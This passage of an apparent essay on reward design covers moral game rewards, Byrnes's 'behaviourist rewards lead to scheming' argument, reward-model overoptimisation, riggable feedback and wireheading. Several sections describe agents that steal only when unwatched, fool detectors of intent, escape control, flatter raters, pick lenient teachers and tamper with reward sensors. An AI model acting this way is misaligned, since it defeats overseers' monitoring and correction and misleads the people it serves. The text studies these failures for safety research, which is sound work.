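| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 |

An agent that counts only its own points gains 1 by defecting, whatever its opponent does. The utilitarian reward favors cooperation, because cooperating adds 2 to the players' combined total in either case. The deontological reward penalizes defection by 3 after the opponent has cooperated.

Designers can also add the deontological reward to the agent's own points. Against an opponent who always cooperates, the agent then gets 3 for cooperating and 4 − 3 = 1 for defecting. Against one who always defects, it gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. With the combined reward, the agent therefore does best by matching its opponent's move, which is not true of either part alone.

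The researchers used the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. Their prompts gave the two moves neutral labels so the model could not just respond to the words "cooperate" and "defect". Training with the moral rewards changed how the model played. When a moral reward replaced a reward based on the model's own points, the model stopped using the selfish strategy it had learned.

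Some of the strategies carried over to other two-player games with small payoff tables, such as Stag Hunt and Chicken. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these games are too similar to the training game, and the training too long, to show that the model learned anything general. That seems right to me, because a model could carry over the habit of choosing a particular option in a payoff table without having a principle it would apply to, say, a customer's refund.

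### Where each rule goes wrong

The utilitarian agent is easy to exploit. Against an opponent who always defects, cooperating produces a total of 4 points per round and defecting produces 2, so the agent keeps cooperating. After ten rounds, it has 0 points and its opponent has 40. The reward depends only on the total, so it would be the same if the agent had taken all 40. A utilitarian agent that planned further ahead might retaliate, but only if it expected this to get the opponent to cooperate, which would raise the total to 6 per round.

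Under the deontological reward, both of the agent's moves earn 0 after the opponent defects, so the reward favors neither forgiving nor retaliating. The model's choice in that case comes from its earlier training or from chance.

The duty can also keep agents cooperating when they would both do better by defecting. Suppose that in another game each player scores 4 when both defect, 1 when both cooperate, and 0 when they differ. Two agents that start by cooperating would both gain by switching, but each receives a penalty of 3 if it defects after the other has cooperated. If the penalty is their only reward, they have no reason to switch. The formula treats defecting after the other has cooperated as wrong, whatever the payoffs of the game.

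Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, acknowledge that rewards like theirs are simple and inflexible and can't adapt to users with different values. They propose combining the fixed rewards with learned reward models, so that a model respects a particular user's moral preferences but keeps a foundation that anyone can inspect. The proposal comes from a position paper, and how well it works will depend on how designers combine the two parts. If they simply add the rewards together, a user's approval worth 4 would outweigh a penalty of 3 for a broken promise, and the agent would again have a reason to break the promise to please the user.

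Neither paper settles whose values the fixed part should contain. Tennant and colleagues put that question outside the scope of their work and treat the values as interchangeable options that a user could choose.

### Scoring the reasons

A reward that depends only on moves also treats a player who cooperates out of duty in the same way as one who is waiting for a better moment to defect. Later researchers have therefore tried to reward moral reasoning. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) kept the points from the prisoner's dilemma but replaced the reward for moral actions with one for the model's stated reasoning:

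R = points + 0.5 × reasoning score

A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the reasoning from 0 to 4. The score depended on whether the reasoning was consistent with deontological ethics, how good it was and whether it supported the chosen move, with marks deducted for attempts to game the score. Nobody had compared this judge's scores with people's moral judgements. Because the judge was a separate model, its score was also external feedback.

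*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) had a model compete in a tournament of moral arguments that it judged itself. The researchers took the dilemmas from old novels such as *Les Misérables* and used a logic solver to confirm that nobody could satisfy all the duties in a dilemma at once. Otherwise, the model might have earned its reward with an easy compromise. Training made the model's judgements more consistent but did not improve its moral judgement on separate tests, perhaps because a tournament of arguments selects for how they sound.

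Both experiments scored text that the model had written. If a model can learn to behave in ways that a judge will score highly, it can also learn to write reasons that will score highly.

### A reward that sees only behaviour

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that this problem affects almost every reward function in use. He calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Examples are a game score and a reward model that reads a chatbot's reply.

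He argues that a penalty designers intend for stealing is actually a penalty for getting caught, because it arrives only when someone or something detects the theft. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes makes the same point about lying. A penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying sound different, but they are identical as computer code.

He then assumes that detection is never complete. Suppose an agent has 100 chances to steal and a monitor is watching during 95 of them. Each theft gives the agent a reward of 1, and each detected theft brings a penalty of 5.

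| Policy | 95 watched chances | 5 unwatched chances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never steal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always steal | −380 | +5 | −375 |
| Steal only when unwatched | 0 | +5 | +5 |

Training would quickly eliminate an agent that always steals, but an agent that steals only when nobody is watching earns the highest total reward. Raising the penalty for getting caught from 5 to 500 does not change this, as long as the agent can tell when it is being watched.

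The argument also depends on the learner being able to make that distinction. Byrnes argues that existing programs already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. Training might settle on the simpler rule, "don't steal", if it fit the evidence as well as a rule with an exception, but the unwatched thefts provide evidence for the more complicated rule.

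The last step is from small violations to large ones. Byrnes compares the agent to a child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure and then sincerely wants to go to outer space. An agent that has found minor, undetected rule-breaking rewarding may similarly come to favour a major opportunity, such as copying itself onto the internet and acquiring money and power there, and would behave well until that opportunity came. Byrnes calls this *scheming*, even if the opportunity never comes.

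He writes mainly about an AI that does not yet exist and would learn and plan roughly as he thinks the human brain does. He extends the argument to future language models only if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning. In his view, this was not true of the models of 2025, which had learned most of their abilities by predicting text. The argument also assumes that training gives an agent motives close to its reward. Whether it does also matters for self-grading.

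### Catching the agent in time

A designer could set traps, offering the agent fake chances to steal and penalising it when it takes one. Byrnes thinks this would mostly teach the agent to recognise traps. A prisoner who has been caught and punished several times still wants to escape, and he will probably leave if a riot later leaves the gate open and the guards gone. Byrnes still recommends traps as a check on whether training has worked.

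Another response is to train the reward model on many more examples of good and bad conduct. Byrnes answers that an agent able to fool people could also fool a model they had trained, particularly with behaviour unlike anything in the examples. Designers could penalise unfamiliar behaviour, but that would also discourage new ideas. A commenter on his essay suggests basing the penalty on the reward model's uncertainty, for instance by subtracting five standard deviations from its estimate. A plan with an estimated reward of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 would then score −2. If a small, safe trial reduced the standard deviation to 0.5, the same plan would score 5.5, so the agent would have a reason to investigate a new idea before acting on it. This helps only if the model's uncertainty is high wherever its estimates are likely to be wrong, and an agent would do best to look for plans that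 the model overrates with low uncertainty.

Developers also already fix bad behaviour by running the agent, noticing what it does wrong, changing the training and trying again. Byrnes accepts that this works for failures people can see, such as the lies of o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, which were obvious and which the company had a strong incentive to remove. The method would fail for an agent that hid its aims until nobody could correct it. Until then, the agent would be a profitable product, so commercial pressure would not expose the fault.

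In the comments, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objects that Byrnes asks too much of the monitors, which only need to be good enough that the agent cannot systematically exploit them. Shah thinks the evidence supports the claim that scheming might happen, but not that it will.

The theft example supports part of this objection. Suppose the agent can only guess whether a monitor is watching, and is right with probability q when it thinks nobody is. The average reward for a theft is then 1 − 5(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 0.8. With a penalty of 50, q would have to be above 0.98. Imperfect monitoring can therefore be enough to deter theft if the agent is unsure when it is being watched, and a larger penalty makes the deterrent stronger.

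Byrnes answers that this keeps the agent from acting on its wish to escape control but doesn't remove the wish. He claims only that the agent would want to escape if it were sure of getting away with it, and leaves open whether it ever would be sure. Byrnes and Shah therefore disagree less about monitoring than the essay's title suggests. Shah's standard is the relevant one if a developer needs only good behaviour from an agent that stays uncertain, but the agent's wishes also matter if it may eventually become powerful enough to be sure of getting away with it.

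Shah also points out that training rewards an agent for results within a limited time, so a plan to gain power should appeal to it only if the plan pays off within that time. Byrnes replies that people aren't limited in this way, and gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan. This reply works for agents that plan as people do, the kind Byrnes has in mind, but it is weaker evidence about agents trained in other ways.

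### Human instincts as a model

Byrnes's remedy is to make the reward depend on what the agent is thinking. In the theft example, suppose a detector could read the agent's internal state and impose the penalty of 5 whenever the agent knew it was stealing. An unwatched theft would then earn 1 − 5 = −4. The agent that stole only when unwatched would end with −20, and the one that never stole would have the highest total.

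Byrnes thinks evolution has built something like a reward function that makes people care about others even when unobserved. Many people would feel bad about hurting a stranger even if nobody could find out. In *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* (2025), Byrnes imagines a button that harms aliens so far away that no news of them could reach him. Pressing it would still hurt him, because his brain would produce an unpleasant feeling whenever he thought about their suffering. If such feelings work as rewards and penalties, some reward functions can make a capable learner care about others when unobserved.

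Aversion to spiders is a simpler case. Seeing a large spider is unpleasant, and genes can build a circuit that recognises one by sight, but not a circuit for knowing that a spider is nearby and out of view. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, people would learn to close their eyes. Byrnes suggests that the brain solves this with a learned predictor placed before the reward. The predictor learns from the inborn circuit which thoughts go with spiders, and can then trigger the penalty even when the person only thinks that one is near.

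He proposes a similar arrangement for people. Inborn circuits respond to faces, voices and touch. When these circuits detect someone, a second, learned detector trains on whatever the brain is representing at that moment. When nobody is present, the learned detector stops learning but keeps working, so the thought of an absent friend in pain can still produce a penalty.

Pausing the detector's learning when nobody is there preserves compassion for absent people. Suppose the detector responds to the thought of an absent friend with a strength of 0.8, on a scale where 1 means that a person is certainly there. If it kept learning while the friend was away, each such thought would count as a false alarm. If each false alarm reduced the response by a tenth, the response would fall to about 0.1 after 20 thoughts, and compassion would fade with it. With the pause, the response stays at 0.8.

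Byrnes describes two rewards that this detector could support. *Sympathy reward* makes it pleasant to believe a friend is happy and unpleasant to believe the friend is suffering. *Approval reward* makes it pleasant to believe an admired person thinks well of you. Imagining that person's reaction produces a smaller reward, which people experience as pride. Byrnes guesses that some people imagine such reactions 10,000 times a day.

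To give a machine similar rewards, designers would have to read several things from its internal state:

- whether it is thinking about a real person or, for instance, a character in a story
- whether it believes that person is happy or suffering
- how it expects that person to judge what it is doing
- whether it believes what it is telling them

A behaviourist reward does not have access to any of these. They are also much harder to obtain than the inputs to Tennant's formulas, which are only the players' moves and points.

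Approval reward is an odd remedy for an agent that flatters people, because it depends on what the agent thinks others admire, even when no one is rating its work. Byrnes gives the example of a person who takes pride in wearing baggy jeans because his friends like them. A writing agent with this reward might receive it for an accurate summary if it admired careful editors, or for a flattering one if it admired its users.

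### Fooling the detector

One commenter uses the argument in Byrnes's essay against Byrnes's own solution. An agent that can learn to break rules without getting caught might also learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. It would then be learning to avoid the detector, just as it earlier learned to avoid the monitor. The commenter still expects rewards based on these internal signs to improve on purely behavioural ones.

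Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks curiosity, which is also a reward that depends on the agent's internal state, makes an AI harder to align. Depending on internal state is therefore not enough to exempt a reward from his pessimistic argument, and he says he has not yet explained exactly which rewards of this kind would be exempt.

The theft example suggests how the failure might develop. If the detector misses a fraction m of the agent's thoughts about stealing, an unwatched theft earns 1 − 5(1 − m) on average, which is positive once m exceeds 0.8. The agent does not have to plan this, because training changes the network that produces the thoughts, and any change that lets a theft pass as "borrowing" raises the reward. The detector's score is then a proxy for the agent's intentions, just as a rating is a proxy for quality.

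The pause in learning may make this worse. It preserves what the detector learned while people were present, but the agent's representations of the world can keep changing while it works alone. An unchanged detector might gradually become less accurate at interpreting the agent's internal states, and updating it would require new examples of people and their feelings, which would have to come from outside.

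People feel compassion even when no one is watching, but they can also avoid it by not thinking about those they harm, or by thinking of them as less than human. A machine under much stronger pressure to raise its reward might do the same more thoroughly.

Experiments could test some of this before brain-like AI exists. Another commenter proposes training an agent on a task where it has information it is not supposed to use, such as a coding agent that sometimes sees the tests for its program. Researchers could then penalise internal activity that initially accompanies misuse, and measure how quickly the agent learns to misuse the information in other ways.

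### Instincts that nobody has mapped

Even if the general idea is right, engineers do not have a design to copy. Byrnes locates the brain's reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and says that researchers who connect neuroscience with AI have largely neglected it. He describes his account of social instincts as hypotheses that need much more experimental data, including detailed maps of the brain's connections. He also acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain uses reinforcement learning, partly because they define the term differently.

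The human example is also a limited proof of what is possible. Byrnes claims only that the brain's reward function sometimes leads to compassion and respect for norms. The strength of each drive varies between people, and he thinks an extreme setting of almost any drive causes serious psychological problems. Someone would have to find good settings for a machine by trial and error. Settings that worked in testing could still fail in use, for example if the machine felt compassion for other AI systems but not for people.

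Byrnes returned to the comparison in February 2026 in the essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). A response published two days later discussed where the analogy between such systems and humans holds and where it fails, and Byrnes replied the same day.

A reader of the starter pack suggests working around the gaps in neuroscience by searching for a good reward function in simulations of many interacting agents. Sorg and colleagues searched in a similar way for the reward that made a simulated bird find the most worms. Byrnes objects that a better search method won't help if every candidate reward function would produce a dangerous agent, and he compares such a set of candidates to a "100-dimensional snake pit". He wants more theory first, to identify a family of reward functions that includes at least some safe ones.

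Another reader proposes writing in a different value, caution, which requires no access to the agent's thoughts. The proposal, which the reader attributes to the philosopher William MacAskill, is to train agents to value wealth according to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth and α sets how cautious it is. The value rises with wealth but can never exceed 1. With α = 1 and wealth measured in millions of dollars, a guaranteed $1 million is worth 0.63, while a 50% chance of any fortune is worth at most 0.5. An agent with this preference would rather accept a modest payment for cooperating than gamble on a 50% chance of seizing power.

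Designers would instil the preference by paying the agent during training and letting it see the payments. They would size each payment so that u rises in proportion to the discounted reward at that step. As with potential-based bonuses, the intermediate terms cancel when the steps are added up, so policies rank in the same order by average utility as by average return. This proof doesn't rule out reward hacking, because it shows only that the payments agree with the reward, not that the reward agrees with what the designers want. If the reward is higher for flattering summaries, the agent will earn more for flattery, and the formula can at most make it cautious about gambling with its earnings.

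## Standards learned from people and kept when they leave

A designer needs a formula for a value to write it into a reward function, but people can often recognise good work without one. Another approach is therefore to form the standard from their feedback, store it in the agent, and let the agent apply it alone. Children seem to do something similar when they keep telling the truth after their parents stop checking.

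Like a frozen reward model, this stored standard is an intrinsic reward whose content comes from other people. Its quality depends on how well the agent learned it and on whether the agent could influence what its teachers taught.

### A caregiver who leaves

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) simulates this process. A learner moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. It can turn on the spot or move forward. The environment's only reward is −0.045 for each forward move. A caregiver adds a *social reward* of 0.4 whenever the learner reaches the green square, and the learner then starts again in a new random layout. An episode lasts 20 steps.

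While the caregiver is present, the learner's utility is the environment's reward plus the social reward. If the green square is four forward moves away, the trip brings a penalty of 0.18 and a social reward of 0.4, for a net gain of 0.22. After the caregiver leaves, only the penalty remains, and turning on the spot has no penalty, so a learner that keeps training should stop making the trip. In the simulation, the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, and an ordinary learner's performance rapidly fell to zero.

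Rong and Kleiman-Weiner prevented this with an *internal social reward model*, a neural network that predicts the caregiver's reward from the learner's state and action. It trains on the rewards the learner collected while the caregiver was there. The learner's utility becomes

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

Rₑ is the environment's reward, Rₛ the caregiver's and Rᵢ the internal model's prediction. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, so the prediction replaces the caregiver's reward when the caregiver leaves. With this addition, the learner kept reaching the green square as often as a learner whose caregiver had stayed.

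The internal model also let the learner improve at tasks the caregiver had never rewarded. The researchers trained learners with one obstacle for 6,000 episodes, then removed the caregiver and put five obstacles in the grid. Learners that continued to train on their internal reward did significantly better than learners that had stopped training. The learners using internal reward did not differ significantly from those that still received the caregiver's real rewards, although ten runs could be too few to detect a modest difference.

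A reward model may generalise to new layouts better than a policy because its task is easier. The policy has to produce a whole sequence of correct moves, and extra obstacles change that sequence. The reward model only has to recognise the move that reaches the green square, however many obstacles there are.

In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second agent reached the green square. A boulder blocked that agent's path, and only the learner could move it. The learner kept clearing the path after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a real caregiver might more naturally give the reward as soon as the learner moved the boulder. The learner could then conclude that moving boulders was the goal and might keep moving boulders that blocked nobody.

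### Too little teaching

The internal model worked because it was trained on enough rewards. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner repeated the experiment with an internal model trained on one twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the learner's internal reward rose while the number of goals it reached fell. The learner had learned to move in loops that the internal model scored highly, without reaching the green square.

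A single wrong prediction could produce such a loop. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.4 for a move onto an ordinary square. A loop of four forward moves that includes this square earns 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22, as much as reaching a goal four moves away. The learner can repeat the loop without finding its way through a new layout.

Each doubling of the number of rewards used to teach the model cut its average squared error about tenfold. If that trend held throughout, a model with one twelfth of the data would have an error nearly 4,000 times as large.

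This suggests that a caregiver should stay until more teaching is no longer worth its cost. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner express the condition as

∂B/∂n < ∂C/∂n

where n is the amount of feedback, B is the benefit of a more accurate internal model, and C is the cost of providing the feedback, including the delay to the learner's independence. They add that a learner can estimate the benefit only weakly, because it does not know what situations it will meet. They suggest that for people, cultural evolution could have settled roughly how long childhood teaching should last.

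The simulation shows that a learned reward can preserve behaviour that would otherwise disappear, and that an agent can exploit the reward if the model behind it is poor. It is weak evidence about standards for complicated work, because the caregiver rewards one visible event, never makes a mistake and can't be flattered, so a network can learn the rule almost perfectly. An accurate summary of an article is harder to recognise than the simulation's green goal, because it has no marker as clear as colour.

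### Frozen reward models under pressure

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that training a chatbot on a frozen reward model is a similar arrangement, with human annotators in the role of the caregiver. The reward model learned from replies that the original policy wrote, so its task gets harder as training changes the policy, which begins to write replies unlike any the annotators judged.

Researchers call reward hacking *over-optimisation* when it comes from optimising a proxy too far. The theorem on hackable rewards shows that this can happen with almost any imperfect reward model, but not when it will begin. To measure when it begins, researchers need a score for true quality. They usually let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people, train smaller proxy models on its choices, and track how the gold score changes as they optimise for a proxy.

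Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They tested reinforcement learning and *best-of-n* sampling, in which a model writes n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured how strongly each method optimized the proxy by *KL divergence*, which is 0 for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy's probabilities move away from their starting values. For best-of-n, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 0.6 for the best of 4 replies and 8.0 for the best of 8,192.

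For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score rises to 1.36 when d is about 2.7, then falls back to zero when d is about 7.4. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same curve fitted methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Removing the frozen model therefore doesn't remove the problem.

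These early results left the effect of the amount of feedback unclear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the average improvement that M comparisons can support:

improvement ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence allowed, σ is the spread of quality among possible replies, and p is the fraction of all replies that would suit a given prompt. If σ and p are both 1, the improvement is at most 3.8 with 600 comparisons and at most 5.2 with 300,000. Five hundred times as much feedback raises the limit by only 37%. With little optimisation, the amount of feedback hardly matters, because at K = 2 the limit is 2 in both cases.

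To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 choices by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then found the n that gave each proxy its highest gold score. With the smallest proxy and error-free choices, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best n, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The tests selected or reweighted finished replies instead of training a policy, and no people took part.

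The researchers chose n by looking at the gold score, which a developer does not have. Their theory suggests letting K grow in step with log(pM) instead. A policy held below that level makes less use of the feedback than it could, while one pushed above it risks over-optimisation. But p is a simplified measure of how far feedback on one prompt applies to another, and real datasets do not include a value for it.

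The same divergence appears when researchers train policies. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained to answer medical questions, with a reward based on fixed written criteria. On a separate medical test, its gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined over the next 360 steps, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on scientific questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

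*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the problem in a much larger model than most experiments use. As training raised the model's score from a helpfulness reward model, its performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. This evidence is less direct, because a helpfulness score isn't meant to measure programming ability, but it shows how a policy can lose a skill that isn't rewarded.

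### Errors at the top of the scale

With an imperfect reward model, quality does not always peak and then decline. Some errors, such as a constant added to every score, do no harm because they leave the ranking of replies unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can also rise steadily, fall immediately, or fall and later recover, depending on the conditions.

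A reward model's errors matter most among the best replies, because optimisation makes those replies more common. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models with different errors. When a reward model reversed the order of the best replies, the policy's performance could look acceptable at first but collapsed under stronger optimisation. When a reward model ranked a small top group correctly, such as the best 10%, but misjudged all the others, the policy still did nearly as well as possible under moderate optimisation.

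A frozen reward model has the least training data on excellent replies, because the earlier policy that produced the data rarely wrote them. Testing the model on more replies of the same kind may not expose this weakness. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before they score. They beat simpler ones on validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained on their scores.

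### Calling the raters back

Developers can collect ratings of the policy's new replies, retrain the reward model and then continue training the policy. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this on a small language model. Another gold model, in place of people, supplied preferences on 1,000 instructions in each round.

The reward models became harder to exploit with each round, and the gold score rose. Keeping all the earlier comparisons worked much better than the alternatives, which suggests that a standard improves when new lessons don't replace old ones. For most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

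When Wolf and colleagues started each round with the previous policy, it often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Restarting from the original policy each time was more reliable, but it limited how far the policy could develop. Correcting a faulty standard may therefore not be enough to correct an agent that has already trained on it.

Each time the raters return, the standard loses some of the independence that the frozen model provided, and the agent gets a chance to tamper with their feedback. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes gaming a reward model, which a more accurate model could in principle prevent, from tampering with the process that produces the reward. Tampering with the feedback that trains the reward model corrupts the standard before anyone freezes it.

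### Choosing a lenient teacher

Suppose the summary writer can ask either of two raters, Ann or Ben, and adopts the standard of whichever one it asks. Ann is lenient, and the writer can earn 0.9 per summary by her standard. Ben is strict, and it can earn only 0.6 by his. If the writer maximizes reward and knows how strict each rater is, it will ask Ann because her standard is easier to meet, and then apply that standard faithfully.

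Armstrong and colleagues use a similar example, in which a child adopts the career that one parent recommends and can choose which parent to ask. They define a *learning process* as a rule that gives the probability of each reward function after each possible history of actions and observations. Two properties describe how much control the agent has over it:

- A process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over everything that might happen.
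- A process is *influenceable* unless the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, about which the agent's observations are evidence.

Every riggable process is influenceable, but some influenceable processes are not riggable. The difference depends on what the agent knows about its raters.

| What the agent knows | If it asks Ann | If it asks Ben | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
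| Ann is lenient and Ben is strict | Lenient standard | Strict standard | Riggable |
| A separate coin toss decided whether each rater is lenient or strict | Even chance of either | Even chance of either | Influenceable, not riggable |
| Both apply the same house style, equally likely to be lenient or strict | Even chance of either | The answer Ann would give | Uninfluenceable |

With separate coin tosses, the agent can't expect an easier standard from one rater than from the other. But if Ann and Ben happen to disagree, its choice of rater still determines which standard it adopts. With a house style, the agent adopts the same standard whichever rater it chooses, because both report the same fact.

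An agent can sometimes exploit a process that it cannot rig. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss and receive a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward, so that it earns 1 when the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the program cannot rig the process. It will still reverse the reward, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

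A riggable process can also lead an agent to accept a sure loss, by every standard it might learn, to control which one it learns. Suppose that asking Ann reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 and asking Ben does not. The agent still asks Ann, because 0.8 is more than 0.6. Yet by either person's standard, it would have received 0.1 more if it had asked Ben. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent acting optimally never accepts such a loss when the process is unriggable.

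They trained simple agents to show this behaviour in a grid containing two parents, some money and a stethoscope. The banker reward function gave 10 for the money, the doctor reward function gave 1 for the stethoscope, and each step subtracted 0.1. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent had this information. It avoided asking them, so its reward remained an equal mix of the two reward functions, and it went straight to the money. This earned it 4.9 under the mix but −0.1 under the doctor reward function, where it could have earned 0.9.

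In another test, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent went to the mother to hear an answer it already knew, because only hearing it would change its reward function. The detour reduced its reward from 9.9 to 9.5.

### Learning about a fixed fact

An agent with an uninfluenceable process treats its standard as it would treat the temperature outside. It can read a thermometer and change its mind, but choosing to read one does not make the day warmer. In symbols,

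P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ)·P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The history h tells the agent which environment it is probably in, and the environment determines how likely each reward function R is. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, in which evidence changes the probability of a fact but not the fact itself.

Suppose the house style is equally likely to be strict or lenient, and a rater reports it correctly 80% of the time. A report of "strict" raises the probability of a strict style from 0.5 to 0.8, and a report of "lenient" lowers it to 0.2. The two reports are equally likely, so the average is still 0.5. A more accurate rater would move the agent's belief further either way, but no choice of rater makes the agent expect a more lenient answer. The agent still has a reason to ask, because the answer helps it follow the house style. The person's decision served as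 evidence in the same way in the off-switch game.

An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process can still learn about the wrong fact. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected rewards, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The best behaviour is then the same under both, so even the chess program that loses on purpose has such a counterpart. The designer has to choose a fact that captures what people want and protect it from the agent.

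The timing of the feedback can provide that protection. An agent told to follow the standard that someone sealed in an envelope an hour ago can only discover what it is, but an agent told to follow whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the standard itself. Armstrong and colleagues suggest telling the agent to follow what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

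A frozen reward model is a standard fixed in advance, because annotators supplied the ratings before the policy began to train on them. Retraining it on ratings of the policy's latest work lets that work change the standard. An agent that planned across several rounds might produce work that made the next reward model score more leniently. Wolf and colleagues did not test this in their experiments, because they trained their small policies only on the current round's reward.

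The instruction about what would have happened is much harder to implement than to state. In the simulations, the designers made the mother's answer the correct one. For real raters, someone would have to define what counts as asking, who counts as a rater, and what the rater would have said in a situation that never occurred. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process therefore requires designers to settle a great deal in advance and makes it harder for people to correct a mistake later.

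Two papers describe less complete protections. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) discusses *decoupled feedback*, in which people judge hypothetical situations instead of what the agent has just done, so the agent's current conduct has less effect on what they teach it. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an agent with many evaluators, some of whom reward whatever it already prefers. The agent uses a separate, much rarer signal only to check which evaluators are reliable, and gives the others less weight. This check would keep the summary writer from benefiting from Ann's leniency for long, unless the writer could influence the check too.

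### Reward as evidence of what someone wants

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) applies the idea of learning about a fixed fact to the reward signal. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a reason to wirehead, for instance by altering its reward sensor. In *value reinforcement learning*, the agent instead assumes that a person has a *utility function* u, which gives the true value of each state of the world. The agent does not know u and treats each reward as evidence about it.

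That change alone is not enough, because the agent can manufacture the evidence. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program, and their numbers can also be applied to the summary writer. Suppose the summary writer assigns probability 2/3 to a person wanting accuracy and 1/3 to the person wanting flattery. A flattering summary is worth −1 to someone who wants accuracy and +1 to someone who wants flattery. An accurate, dull summary is worth 0 to both.

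| Action | Reward the agent expects to see | Value to the agent without a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate summary, working sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Flattering summary, working sensor | −1 with probability 2/3, +1 with probability 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Flattering summary, sensor fixed at +1 | +1 | +1 |

Only a person who wants flattery would give +1 to a flattering summary. If the agent writes one and fixes the sensor at +1, it therefore becomes certain that the person wants flattery and judges its work excellent by that standard. Everitt and Hutter prove that an unconstrained agent of this kind always values actions exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner does.

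Their solution is to restrict which actions the agent may consider. The agent has two sets of beliefs about reward. B(r | s) is the probability that its sensor will show reward r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability that r is the true value of that state, given what the agent currently believes about the person. An action is *consistency-preserving* if, in every state s that it might lead to,

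B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r

Fixing the sensor breaks this rule. The agent is certain that the sensor will show +1, so B is 1, but it gives only a one-in-three chance that the flattering summary deserves +1, so C is 1/3. With a working sensor, both probabilities are 1/3 and the action is allowed. Among the allowed actions, the agent compares

V(a) = Σ B(s | a)·C(u)·u(s)

where the sum runs over all states and utility functions. The observed reward has dropped out of the formula. The accurate summary has a value of 0 and the flattering one −1/3, so the agent writes the accurate one.

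The agent can still learn, because the rule restricts what the agent expects to believe on average, not what it believes after seeing a particular reward. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a refrigerator for milk. Deciding to look should not change your estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes would break the rule, because you would know in advance what you would see.

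In a small simulation with 20 states and ten possible utility functions, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which a false sensor showed the highest reward. The constrained agent chose only consistency-preserving actions, which all left the sensor working under most settings.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- B and C agree whenever the sensor is working.
- The agent always has at least one consistency-preserving action.
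- The sensor fails only if the agent deliberately interferes with it.

The agreement between B and C is the hardest to arrange. A designer has to give the agent initial beliefs about what people might want, and these must match the agent's predictions of reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this outside simple cases. In their simulation, they worked backwards from two states where they knew the sensor worked. Their proof also covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, while most agents learn over many steps.

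The model also makes a more basic assumption, that the person always signals the true value of the state and only the agent's sensor can distort that signal. A user who gives 0.9 to a flattering summary with a made-up fact violates this assumption. The sensor would report the rating correctly, and the agent would take it as good evidence that the user wants summaries like that one.

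## Confidence and agreement as rewards for language models

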